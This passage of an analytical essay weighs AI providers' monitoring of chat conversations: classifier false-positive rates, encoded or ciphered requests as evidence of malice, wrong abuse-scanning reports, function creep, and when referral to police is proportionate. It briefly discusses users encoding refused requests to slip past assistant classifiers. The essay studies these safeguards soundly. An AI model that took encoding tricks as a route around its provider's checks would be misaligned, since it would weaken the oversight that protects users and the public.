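Encoding matters more when other evidence has already raised the odds of malice. If a user's earlier messages had made the chance of malice 10%, multiplying the odds by 20 would raise it to about 69%. But the multiplier depends on the situation. Security analysts routinely paste in encoded text, so among people asking about malicious programs the multiplier may be close to 1, and encoding would be almost no evidence of malice. If a user encodes a request that the assistant has just refused in plain English, the multiplier could be in the hundreds.

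Under the instructions that Sharma and colleagues published, Anthropic's 2025 classifier for users' requests had to flag any attempt to teach the assistant a cipher or a new language, "regardless of the actual content". It also had to flag anything completely unintelligible so that someone could investigate. The first rule covered a novelist teaching Claude the grammar of an invented language. That rule protected the system against coded answers, but a flag was little evidence of the novelist's intent.

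China's national internet filter, the Great Firewall, treats unreadable traffic as suspect on a much larger scale. Since November 2021 it has blocked some connections only because their contents look random, as strongly encrypted data does. It targets software that gets around censorship by encrypting everything it sends, including the opening bytes that normally identify the type of traffic. The firewall lets through connections that resemble familiar web traffic or contain enough readable characters, and may block the rest.

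Wu and colleagues worked out these rules by sending test connections from computers inside China to servers abroad (*How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, 2023). They then simulated the rules on real traffic at an American university and estimated that applying them everywhere would wrongly block about 0.6% of ordinary connections, or 600,000 in every 100 million. That is twelve times the false-positive rate in the example above. The censors seem to have found this rate too high, since they applied the rules only to the addresses of certain foreign data centres and blocked only about a quarter of qualifying connections.

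The Great Firewall's operators can infer much more from traffic that looks random than an assistant's provider can from text that is encoded. Nearly all the traffic the firewall is meant to block looks random, compared with 0.6% of other traffic, so looking random multiplies the odds that traffic is a target by more than 160. The censors also object to encryption whatever it contains, while a provider objects only to certain contents and can usually decode the text to check for them. The provider therefore has much less reason to judge text by its appearance.

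### How often assistants' classifiers are wrong

The first classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested were unusable because they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily have been anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

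The 2026 system reduced the figure to 0.05%. Anthropic describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the share of all traffic that the system flagged. Some of the flagged traffic may have been harmful, so the rate of mistakes could be slightly lower than 0.05%. At 0.05%, a user who has 2,000 exchanges with Claude in a year would get one refusal.

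However, some users would face more mistaken refusals than others. Sharma and colleagues also ran the 2025 classifiers on harmless chemistry questions from two standard tests. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, which resemble those in school and college exams, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which experts wrote to be difficult even for other experts. Most users would never see a mistaken refusal, but a doctoral student who asked twenty questions like those in GPQA could expect about five.

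Of 1,000 real users' conversations about chemistry from the WildChat collection, the model itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. That additional 3.4% was about nine times the extra refusal rate for Claude's users in general.

Larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on the difficult questions at the same level of protection, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry and expect the problem to shrink. The newer system may already do much better, but its 0.05% rate is also an average, and the rate among chemists could be much higher.

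Classifiers that watch for encoding would burden a different group, including security analysts, puzzle-setters and people who write in cipher for privacy. They could also burden speakers of languages that a filter handles badly, as Zychlinski and Kainan's basic test handled Chinese and Arabic. These people would face the same error repeatedly, because it comes from their work or their language. A provider that publishes only an average error rate can truthfully report that errors are rare even if its system is nearly useless to some customers.

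### Wrong reports from message scanning

Message scanning has a longer record of mistakes than AI assistants do, although the official figures are hard to interpret. Germany's interior ministry, federal criminal police and child-abuse commissioner (2025) said that the police received 205,728 reports from the American clearing house NCMEC in 2024. Of these, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and 99,375 (48%) were not. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, found that in June 2026 the police were receiving more than 500 reports a day, about half of them irrelevant.

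Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, says the irrelevant half are false reports that intrude on the intimate privacy of minors. Her privacy complaint is fair, since strangers may have examined these people's lawful pictures. But 48% is not a classifier's error rate, because American and German law differ, and software and an American reviewer can both follow their instructions correctly and still report something that is legal in Germany. Calculating the software's false-positive rate would also require the number of harmless pictures it checked and didn't report, which the figure doesn't include.

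Software can correctly identify abuse material and still lead to a report about an innocent person. Vera Wilde's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Internet Policy Review, 2026) describes a series of such cases. In 2024, specialist prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open around 2,300 investigations because criminals had hijacked innocent people's social media accounts and used them to post abuse material. A prosecutor had to read every report before dropping it. The office has thirteen prosecutors for this work, and in 2025 they completed about 14,800 investigations.

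Users of AI assistants could face the same problem if someone stole their accounts or if they pasted in coded text that someone else wrote.

Wilde also reports that the same prosecutors' office tested classifiers for sorting material that police had already seized from suspects. The classifiers wrongly flagged 5% to 7% of harmless pictures, including flowers and a baby in a nappy. The office had tuned them to miss as little as possible, which is sensible when police already have a suspect's computer. The same setting would be disastrous for scanning everybody's messages, because even at 5%, 100 million harmless pictures would produce five million false flags.

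A company can measure how often its flags for new abuse material are wrong by having people check a random sample of them, though nobody can measure what share of unknown material a classifier misses. Wilde therefore goes a little too far in arguing that the error rate of a search for new material cannot be established even in principle, because nobody has a complete set of unknown abuse pictures to test against. The figures are missing partly because they were not collected. The European Commission says that the companies did not use its standard reporting form and that differences between their data remain. *Chat control evaluation report*, on Breyer's website, quotes the Commission as conceding that "available data are insufficient" for a judgement on proportionality.

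Police can add their own mistakes. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the German federal police accused a hosting company of distributing child abuse material, citing two legal YouTube videos. The police had evidently not watched the videos, and they admitted the error only after a journalist asked about it.

### A father who photographed his son for a doctor

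Kashmir Hill's New York Times article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) documents one wrong report in detail. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom Hill calls Mark, noticed that his son's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked the parents to send photographs before a video appointment. The doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics, which cured it.

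Mark's phone had automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers, where a classifier that looks for previously unknown abuse images flagged them. Two days after he took them, Google closed his account. He lost his email, contacts, photographs of his son's first years and, because Google was also his phone company, his phone number. He appealed and explained about the doctor, but Google rejected the appeal.

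Google had also reported Mark, and the San Francisco police obtained warrants for his searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but could not reach him by phone or email because Google had cut off both. Mark learned from a letter in December 2021 that he had been investigated. Google refused to restore the account even after the police cleared him.

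A person at Google had reviewed the pictures before the company reported him. Google later told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness. Human review, the usual remedy for a classifier's mistakes, failed because the reviewer lacked the context that showed the pictures were innocent. A parent who shows an assistant such a picture will usually type a question about the swelling, which gives a reviewer a better chance of understanding the picture. The reviewer loses that advantage if the provider's system separates the picture from the conversation, as a hash matcher or image classifier may do.

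### Ranking the costs

Mark suffered several of the consequences that a mistaken flag can have, and they differ greatly in severity.

A mistaken refusal usually does the least harm, because the user knows about it at once and can rephrase the question, look elsewhere or complain. It can still matter a lot in an emergency, such as when someone has mixed two cleaning products and needs to know whether the fumes are dangerous. Repeated refusals can also make the service useless to a chemist who pays for it.

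Losing an account is worse, and how much worse depends on what the account was used for. Someone who occasionally asked an assistant for recipes can open an account elsewhere. A student might lose a year of notes, and a small company might lose the tool that runs its customer service. The provider can reverse the mistake if its appeals process works, but Mark's appeal shows that it may not.

When a stranger reads a private conversation, nobody can undo it. The user often never finds out, which avoids distress but also means they can't appeal. For most people, a trained reviewer briefly reading a harmless chat and dismissing it probably does less damage than a closed account. The review may do more damage to a reporter whose messages identify a source, or a woman whose husband submitted her diary. The exposure is also greater when a reviewer has to decode the text, because the writer took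 particular care to keep it private.

A police visit is the worst of these for the person concerned. It can involve searches, seized computers, arrest, suspicion from neighbours and an encounter with armed officers who expect danger. Being cleared does not fully undo the damage. Correct reports can cause similar harm. According to the German commissioner's *Zahlen und Fakten* (2026), 15,161 of the 34,819 people whom German police suspected of offences involving child abuse images in 2025 were under 18. Many young suspects had filmed themselves or forwarded something without thinking.

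Self-censorship is hard to place in this order because it affects people no system has flagged. Each of them may hold back only one question, but across hundreds of millions of users the loss could exceed all the others.

The best evidence that monitoring deters people from reading about sensitive subjects comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban". Views had been rising before the revelations, but then dropped suddenly by between 20% and 30%, depending on the calculation, and kept declining. Reading an encyclopaedia is legal, and most of those readers were presumably curious about the news.

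For *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2017) asked people to rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble, then compared Google search volumes in eleven countries before and after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches also fell for personally sensitive terms, which had nothing to do with terrorism.

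Neither study could follow individuals, so something else that changed in June 2013 might explain part of the decline. For *Under Surveillance*, Stoycheff (2016) instead ran an experiment with 255 participants. She reminded some of them that the government monitored the internet, then asked all of them how willing they would be to discuss a divisive news story on Facebook. The reminder made people less willing to speak if they believed that others disagreed with them. The effect was concentrated among those who thought the monitoring was justified, so people who support surveillance can still be inhibited by it.

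These studies concern government surveillance. A company's monitoring of its assistant may have a smaller effect, or a larger one because people tell an assistant more than they type into a search box. Innocent people would have the most reason to hold back if they thought the system often made mistakes, since they have little to fear from one that never does. A study of what Claude's users asked before and after the widely covered Florida arrest would be a useful test.

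### The threats that a system misses

A system that flags nothing would look best if we counted only false positives, but missed threats also have victims. Eight people died in Tumbler Ridge after OpenAI decided against a referral. In the example at the start, 81 of the 581 flags were real threats, or about one in seven. Most police forces would welcome tips if one in seven led to someone about to attack people, and would think it reckless to discard them all because the other six were wrong.

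The evidence from child protection is more systematic. According to a paper from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, a considerable part of successful investigations already depends on NCMEC's reports. The number of relevant reports rose from 89,336 in 2023 to 106,353 in 2024. Police also record only a fraction of these crimes. German police recorded 17,126 cases of child sexual abuse in 2025, but the commissioner's office estimates that one in seven or eight adults in Germany suffered sexual violence while growing up.

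The number of cases that would go undetected without scanning is harder to estimate. The German police predicted that reports would fall drastically when the EU's exemption lapsed in April 2026. Meister found that reports declined only slightly, and the police could not establish a concrete connection to the lapse. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had kept scanning on other legal grounds, so the episode does not show what would happen if they stopped.

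Flagging more conversations also helps only up to a point. Suppose the provider in the example loosened its first check to catch 99 threats instead of 90, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.05% to 1%. It would find nine more threats and flag 950,000 more harmless conversations, over 100,000 for each additional threat. If reviewers had to handle them all, they might overlook threats that the stricter setting would also have flagged.

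How strict to be depends on what the flag will do to the person. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged conversation contains a real threat, *B* the benefit of acting if it does, and *C* the cost of acting if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile on balance when `p × B` is greater than `(1 − p) × C`, which is the same as:

`p > C ÷ (B + C)`

To use this, one has to decide how many harmless people it is acceptable to affect for each real threat. Someone who would accept reading 50 strangers' conversations to find one threat is treating the benefit of finding it as 50 times the harm of reading one stranger's conversation. The flag then has to be right at least once in 51 times, or about 2% of the time. The ratios below are illustrative, and readers may well prefer others.

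| Consequence of the flag | Harmless people affected for each real threat, at most | Flags that must be right |
|---|---|---|
| A second automatic check | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| A refused answer | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A person reads the conversation | 50 | 2% |
| The provider closes the account | 4 | 20% |
| The provider tells the police | 1 | 50% |

With these ratios, the first classifier's flags, of which 0.18% were right, would justify a second check or a refusal but not human review. After the second check, 14% of the flags would be right, enough to justify having a person read the conversations but not closing the accounts. If the reviewers then kept 90% of the real threats and 5% of the harmless conversations, about 73 real threats and 25 harmless conversations would remain. Roughly 74% of the cases would then be real, enough to justify a referral to the police. The police would still receive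 reports on about 25 innocent people, and 27 of the original 100 threats would have been missed.

These percentages are averages over many flags, so a provider should use the best estimate for the specific conversation. A user who names a school, a weapon and tomorrow's date may justify a call to the police within minutes, but a vague remark in a partly decoded message doesn't, even if the same classifier flagged both.

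People who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about how many mistaken police visits are acceptable to prevent one massacre. Someone who would accept nine needs only 10% of referrals to be right, so the 14% after the second check would be enough. But a referral prevents a massacre only if the police can act on it. If they could stop one attack in ten, the expected benefit of each correct referral would be a tenth as large, and 53% of referrals would have to be right. British Columbia's claim that one telephone call could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting therefore bears on how low OpenAI's threshold for referrals should have been.

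By the table's figures, one in 50,000 users (0.002%) who send encoded text with nothing else suspicious about it is malicious. That rate would justify an automatic attempt to decode and check the text, but it would have to be 50 times higher to justify a refusal and about 1,000 times higher to justify having a person read the text.

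## Function creep

Someone who accepts that reviewers may read 50 strangers' conversations to find one planned killing has not agreed to let them read 50 to find one unpaid tax bill. The cost of mistaken flags is therefore acceptable only while the provider keeps using the system for the purpose that justified it. Function creep is the spread of a monitoring system beyond the purposes, people or content for which its makers introduced it. It can happen by four routes:

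- New categories of content: a classifier that looks for weapons instructions starts to look for tax evasion as well.
- Lower thresholds for action: reviewers who used to call the police only about a named target and a date start to call about vaguer threats.
- New users of the data: lawyers, police or product teams obtain conversations that the provider kept for another reason.
- New places where the system runs: a provider extends a check from its own servers to other companies' products or to people's phones.

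A useful test for function creep is whether the new use would have needed a separate argument when the system began. Function creep does not include growth in use, such as police sending twice as many warrants because twice as many suspects use chatbots. It also does not include corrections, where a provider changes a rule because the old one was failing at its purpose, though a correction may or may not be justified.

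### Why a monitoring system might spread

The argument from function creep accepts that a system may be harmless today and objects to what it will become. It has three premises:

1. Whoever runs the system can repurpose it cheaply.
2. People with the power to repurpose it have reasons to do so.
3. No reliable barrier stops them.

If all three are true, the system will probably spread to other uses, and anyone deciding whether to allow it should count the harm of those later uses too.

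There is good evidence that repurposing is cheap. In 2004 the British telecoms company BT introduced a filter called Cleanfeed to block web pages on the Internet Watch Foundation's list of child abuse material. In 2011 film studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The court ordered BT to use Cleanfeed for this, and the judge considered the cost modest because BT already had the technology.

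An assistant's monitor may be even easier to repurpose. Anthropic trains its classifiers from a written list of rules, so adding a subject means writing new rules, generating examples and retraining. A reasoning model that checks conversations may need only another paragraph of instructions. The provider can also run the new check on stored conversations, including those from before the check existed. Acting on the results takes more work because somebody has to read the false flags that every new category produces, so automatic checks can spread faster than human review.

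People in a position to repurpose monitoring systems often want to do so. In 2023, Balkan Insight reported on a meeting where the European Commission and Europol, the EU's police agency, discussed the scanning law proposed in May 2022. Europol's officials suggested that detection would also help with other areas of crime, and they wanted the police to receive the resulting data unfiltered. Governments also want new systems. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* mentions that accounts linked to the Chinese government had asked OpenAI's models for proposals to monitor social media on a large scale.

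A provider has its own reasons to expand monitoring. Victims' families can sue it over a missed threat, as they did after Tumbler Ridge, but users seldom find out that a reviewer has read their harmless conversations, so they seldom sue. This encourages the provider to flag too much. Reviewers' wages and the risk of losing customers discourage excessive flagging, though probably less strongly after a widely reported killing.

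Apple dropped its scanning plan after public criticism, and the European Parliament won an exception for encrypted messages, although that exception may not survive in the permanent law. The claim that no reliable barrier exists is therefore too strong. Still, a provider that can read its users' conversations cannot guarantee what it, or a government, will do with them in ten years.

Levy and Robinson call the problem "mission creep" and think it can be solved, though they expect the legal and policy problems to be harder than the technical ones. Their single audited list would not have prevented the Cleanfeed order, which a judge issued openly, or Europol's request for the data that scanning produces.

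### A supported prediction or a slippery slope

To support a prediction of function creep, a person has to identify the next step, who would take it, why they would want to, and which barrier would have to fail. Without those details, they are making a slippery-slope argument, which is only a claim that a first step makes a terrible last step possible. In 2010 someone could have supported a prediction that a court would order the use of Cleanfeed against piracy, because the studios wanted it, the filter existed and copyright law allowed such orders. The claim that checking for poison recipes will lead to arrests for political jokes is a slippery-slope argument until someone identifies the steps in between.

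Function creep that depends on a long chain of steps is less likely than it sounds. If each of four steps has a 70% chance of following the one before, the chance of reaching the last is about 24%. However, an early step can make later ones more likely. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh pointed out in 2003 that a city that has already paid for street cameras can add face recognition at a much lower cost than a city without them, so voters who would have rejected the two together may accept face recognition later. Similarly, a provider that already decodes every Base64 string to look for weapons instructions needs little extra work to search those strings for something else.

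### OpenAI's criteria for telling the police

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) provides a baseline. A small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI might refer the case to the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm, because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

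On 26 February 2026, O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI had begun refining these criteria several months earlier with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The company had made them "more flexible" because a user might be about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. The work seems to have begun before the Tumbler Ridge shooting on 10 February, so it was not simply a response to the public anger that followed. O'Leary also promised to keep strengthening the criteria in light of the shooting and to periodically reassess how readily the automated systems flag possible violence.

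OpenAI's wording had also changed by 28 April, when it described the procedure publicly. In August 2025 the company wrote that it "may" refer a case, but in April it wrote that "we notify law enforcement". The earlier post specified serious physical harm, while the later one required only a credible risk of "harm to others". These differences may come from loose drafting, but a reviewer who took them literally could report a planned burglary only under the later version.

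On 30 October, OpenAI announced the number of referrals for the previous quarter. According to Rijo, the company also said it still relied on mental-health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. Rijo mentions no new criteria.

Dropping the requirement for a stated target, means and time is a justified correction, because the old rule could miss a dangerous person who did not reveal one of those details. The purpose is still to prevent imminent violence. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* describes a Florida case that shows the kind of danger the criteria are meant to address. According to a police affidavit, OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Police found that he had also been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation.

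Even a correction can lower the threshold for reporting harmless people, and OpenAI has not published how many more of them it now reports. A partly deciphered message with no target or date would seldom have qualified for reporting under the old rule but could under the flexible one, so the reviewer has to consider how much of the apparent threat comes from the decoding. If OpenAI used the broader word "harm" to start reporting damage to property or reputations, that would be function creep, because preventing deaths does not justify those reports.

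### More alerts and more restrictions

OpenAI's alerts to parents have expanded from acute distress to include bans for violence. In August 2026, the company planned to add alerts about eating disorders within weeks, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that by October OpenAI was working on alerts about teenagers whose accounts it pauses because they repeatedly discuss violence.

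Extending alerts for parents to cover eating disorders is function creep through new categories of content, although the recipients are the same and each addition has a sensible reason. Eating disorders can kill, and a parent may be able to help. But these alerts need their own justification, because the danger usually develops more slowly than in a suicidal crisis, leaving more time to encourage the teenager to tell someone herself. A private word for skipping meals is also easier to misread than a direct statement about suicide. OpenAI has not said which subjects it will keep out of the alerts.

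Some of the October changes restrict ChatGPT's answers but don't involve reporting anyone. ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even those who show no sign of violent intent. It will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. These limits may frustrate users such as history students, but they are not function creep in monitoring unless OpenAI also starts flagging people for asking.

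Detection is also becoming available in new places. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a new tool for detecting abuse material, and resources for developers, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. If other companies used such a tool for the same purpose, its use would expand, but the reasons for it would change little. Installing it on phones to check private messages would require having the whole argument about client-side scanning again.

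### Requests from governments

The first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data became public in October 2025. The suspected administrator of several child abuse sites had described his use of ChatGPT to an undercover agent and shared some prompts and replies. The government asked OpenAI who had written two of these distinctive exchanges, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) considers this warrant properly limited but expects many more, because any company that stores readable data will eventually receive requests for it.

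The numbers have since risen quickly. The 2025 figures come from OpenAI's report on that half-year, and the 2026 figures come from its transparency page.

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content, such as prompts and replies | 75 | 146 |
| Other data, such as names and payment details | 224 | 620 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, and to only one of the ten emergency requests. OpenAI counts American national-security requests separately, and the law allows it to publish only a range, which was 0 to 249.

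Pfefferkorn reports 71 requests for the second half of 2024. The three types in the table add up to 794 for the first half of 2026, about eleven times as many. ChatGPT's audience did not grow nearly that fast, so investigators must have become more likely to make requests. This is still mainly growth in the use of an existing power. Police have long been able to obtain a suspect's letters and emails with a warrant, and a chatbot's records are another source of evidence.

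Harm monitoring would become function creep if investigators began with a subject and asked for everyone who had discussed it. Courts have allowed this kind of request for Google searches, through reverse keyword warrants. A request for everyone who searched for the address of a burned house could identify the arsonist, but also party guests and delivery drivers.

Encoded text could make a reverse warrant either very narrow or very broad. If detectives found a 200-character note in an unknown cipher, they could ask a provider to identify anyone who had submitted that exact text, and the answer would probably be one person or nobody. If they asked for everyone who had submitted text in cipher that month, they would get the names of teachers, puzzle-setters and diarists. The second request would be much easier to fulfil if the provider already labelled encoded conversations for its own safety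 checks.

### The contractors of Project Lily

The new readers include contractors as well as police and courts. Drawing on leaked documents and prompts, Cox (2026) revealed in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* in September that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, under the codename Project Lily. The contractors look for faults such as flattery, or the model describing itself as if it were human. These reviews improve the product and don't depend on any suspicion that the user has done something wrong.

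*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the contractors do not see usernames but can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes past uses of the service and roughly where the person lives. OpenAI first runs the text through a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal details, but it acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when it has little context.

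Both weaknesses matter for opaque input. A home address in Base64 does not look like an address, and the filter may miss a nickname in a deciphered diary that could identify the writer to anyone who knows her. If the assistant decoded the text, its reply would also contain the address in plain English, which the filter would be more likely to remove.

Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably did not imagine contractors reading them. When 404 Media, Cox's publication, asked OpenAI where it told users about this, the company replied only after the article appeared, pointing to a help page. OpenAI's help pages had mentioned since ChatGPT's early months that trainers might review conversations. Project Lily is therefore function creep relative to users' own purpose, which was to get an answer, but OpenAI had disclosed the additional purpose to anyone who looked for it.

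A company can largely remove the objection by asking users for consent first. Anthropic also uses human review to improve its models, but told 404 Media that it does so for users who have opted in. But a user who opts in cannot consent for a friend whose letter is in the conversation.

### Stored chats in court

Lawyers in private disputes can obtain conversations too. In 2023 an American teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their services had contributed to social media addiction and mental-health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In one conversation he had asked what his father meant by saying that he would get a million-dollar settlement and asking what would make him happy if that didn't. Three of the companies settled, and he dropped his claim against the fourth. One of his lawyers said the messages did not affect the outcome.

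A Washington Post review, which TechSpot summarises, found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The real number is probably higher, since much evidence never becomes public. Conversations with an assistant generally have none of the legal protection that covers what people tell their lawyer, doctor or therapist. Police may not need the provider's help to get these conversations, because they often find them on a suspect's phone.

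Using the teenager's chats in his own case was growth in use, since people who sue have long had to hand over relevant diaries and emails. A copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI went further. In May 2025 a judge ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted, in case they contained evidence of copying. That requirement ended in September. The judge later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a higher-ranking judge upheld the order in January 2026.

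This function creep extended to new people and a new purpose. Almost none of the people who wrote those conversations were involved in the dispute, and they had not written them for use in a copyright case. The court considered their privacy and limited the disclosure, so the order may still have been justified. But users who had relied on the delete button got less privacy than they probably expected.

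### A duty to be readable

Suppose a provider bans text its monitor cannot read, to stop people from getting encoded weapons instructions. The provider cannot limit the ban to weapons, because it cannot tell what an unreadable message is about. The ban also covers diaries, treasure hunts and reporters' encrypted files from the first day, without any politician or police force having to extend it.

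Several later steps are also easy to foresee. The provider would have to decide who must be able to read the text. If English-speaking reviewers must be able to read it, text in Amharic would not meet the requirement. If words must also have their ordinary meanings, friends who call a party "tea" would break the rule, as would a journalist who writes "Source 1" instead of a name. A user could have to explain her private references to a company before it would help her with a letter.

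Evidence supports part of this prediction. Banning unreadable text takes little effort, and investigators have an obvious interest in readable records. Anthropic's 2025 rule against teaching the model a cipher already applied to every subject, although the system it belonged to was meant to stop weapons instructions. A complete ban on encoding is less likely, because developers are valuable customers who need help with encoded files, and Microsoft itself uses Base64 to protect its models. A flag that businesses, but not private users, can switch off is more likely.

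Monitoring the assistant's answers creates less of this pressure. Suppose the provider requires a plain version of anything the assistant writes about toxic chemicals. That rule covers a known subject and the provider's own product, so it doesn't create a general duty for users to make private writing, such as a diary, readable.

### What could limit the spread

Publishing a narrow list of categories makes changes to it visible. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, links to the previous version so that anyone can compare the two. But the company can rewrite its list at any time, and broad categories can expand without a rewrite. OpenAI's privacy policy, as Gizmodo quoted it in 2025, allowed the company to use personal data to "prevent fraud, illegal activity, or misuse". "Illegal activity" covers more whenever a legislature bans something new. Pfefferkorn asks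 whether OpenAI would resist a warrant for prompts about protests, abortion or a person's immigration status. A list that named planned killings and child abuse would leave much less room for such expansion.

Legal limits on how data may be used are harder for a company to change. European data-protection law requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and restricts its use for incompatible ones. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when a company collects it, even if the recipient could not identify them. As Constantin points out, removing usernames before contractors read a chat therefore does not release OpenAI from that duty. These rules constrain companies more than governments, which can pass a law to permit a new use.

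In the United States, much depends on the provider's own practice. OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before giving US authorities the content of conversations, except in emergencies. Authorities must also identify the account unambiguously, which should block the broadest reverse warrants. Unless the law forbids it or there is an exceptional reason not to, OpenAI tells the user before disclosing anything, which may let the user object in court. The policy is valuable, but it does not cover referrals that OpenAI makes on its own initiative.

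Deleting conversations early is the best protection against purposes that nobody has thought of yet, because a company cannot hand over data it does not have. Google stopped storing Android users' location history when police requests for location data multiplied. But deletion has to come before the request. OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days if an American agency asks, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. The order in the copyright case suspended deletion for millions of people. Early deletion also does not prevent a classifier from checking incoming messages for new subjects.

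An outside auditor can find changes that users cannot see. The auditor would need the classifiers' current and earlier instructions and a sample of flagged conversations, with a record of how the system decoded any opaque text. OpenAI's planned Community Safety Report is a weaker check, because the company has promised only to share "meaningful findings" and will choose them itself. Even a thorough audit can only reveal function creep, so someone other than the auditor must have the power to stop it.

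An expiry date makes supporters of a system justify it again. The EU's temporary exemption for scanning shows the limits of this safeguard, since the largest companies kept scanning after it lapsed. But its renewal gave members of the European Parliament a chance to protect encrypted messages, which would have been harder if the exemption had been permanent. A provider could likewise switch off a flag for encoded text after a year unless published results showed that it had found serious harm that the ordinary checks missed.

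## What monitoring can be justified

A provider that has to justify a flag again after a year needs a standard to judge it by. It can use the proportionality test, which critics of phone scanning also rely on. Under this test, an intrusion must have a legitimate aim, serve that aim, be necessary because nothing milder would work about as well, and do more good than harm. Courts developed the test to restrain governments, and it seldom binds a company directly, but it is a fair one for a company that can read the private writing of hundreds of millions of people.

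Monitoring can't be judged as a whole, because a person could sensibly accept a program that blocks a reply but object to a stranger reading the entire conversation. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the path from a private conversation to a courtroom into five stages: the conversation, detection, human review, referral and later use. At each stage they ask who newly receives the user's words and for what purpose. They compare each answer with the original conversation, because small changes between stages can add up to a large one.

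### The test at each step

Automated screening that can only stop a reply is easy to justify. It aims to keep the provider's own model from helping someone do harm. The model's own refusals are less intrusive, but people sometimes get past them. Screening occasionally blocks a reply wrongly, but it doesn't reveal the user's content to anyone new. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider (2023) argue in *When PETs misbehave* that scanning people's phones reveals something about everyone, because the authorities can infer that a phone is clean if it sends no alert. That objection applies to an assistant if someone outside can see the screening results, but it has little force if the system erases them once the reply is sent.

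A provider can store conversations so that users can return to them, but it needs a separate reason to keep one for safety after the user deletes it. Two good reasons are that some harm shows only over many conversations and that a banned user cannot appeal effectively if the evidence is gone. Both apply mainly to flagged conversations. A provider might defend keeping the rest for a few weeks to look for patterns, but keeping everything for years in case some of it matters is more than necessary.

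Human review lets a stranger read private messages, so it is justified only when an automatic check can't settle a serious doubt. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. A provider could also hide the user's name until someone has to decide whether to make a referral. It should be more careful about hiding the surrounding conversation, because a reviewer without context is likely to repeat Google's mistake about the photographs the father took for the doctor.

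Closing an account reveals nothing new, so the main question is whether it prevents harm. It can stop a fraudster from using the assistant to write letters to victims. It does much less to stop a person who can act without the assistant, and in the Tumbler Ridge case it prevented neither a second account nor the attack. It may also cut off someone in distress from a service that was directing them to help. A warning or a temporary pause is often enough.

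Telling a family member or friend is easier to justify if the user chose that person. In April 2026 OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, who is notified when the user may need support. Contacting a teenager's parents doesn't depend on the teenager's choice. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who had suicidal thoughts, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. Contacting parents is proportionate when a teenager is in immediate danger, unless the danger comes from the parents. A lack of contact doesn't mean a teenager is safe, because language models still miss passive suicidal thoughts, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*.

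Referral to the police needs the strictest conditions. Cheon and colleagues based their conditions largely on three American rules on breaking confidentiality: the federal health-privacy rules, the emergency exception for stored messages, and California's law on therapists.

| Condition for a referral | How strict |
|---|---|
| The harm would be death or serious injury | Required |
| The harm is imminent | Expected, with narrow exceptions |
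| Someone could identify the person, place or group at risk | Expected, with narrow exceptions |
| A person decides, using facts in the conversation, and the provider has published which kinds of fact count | Required |
| The provider sends only what is necessary | Required |
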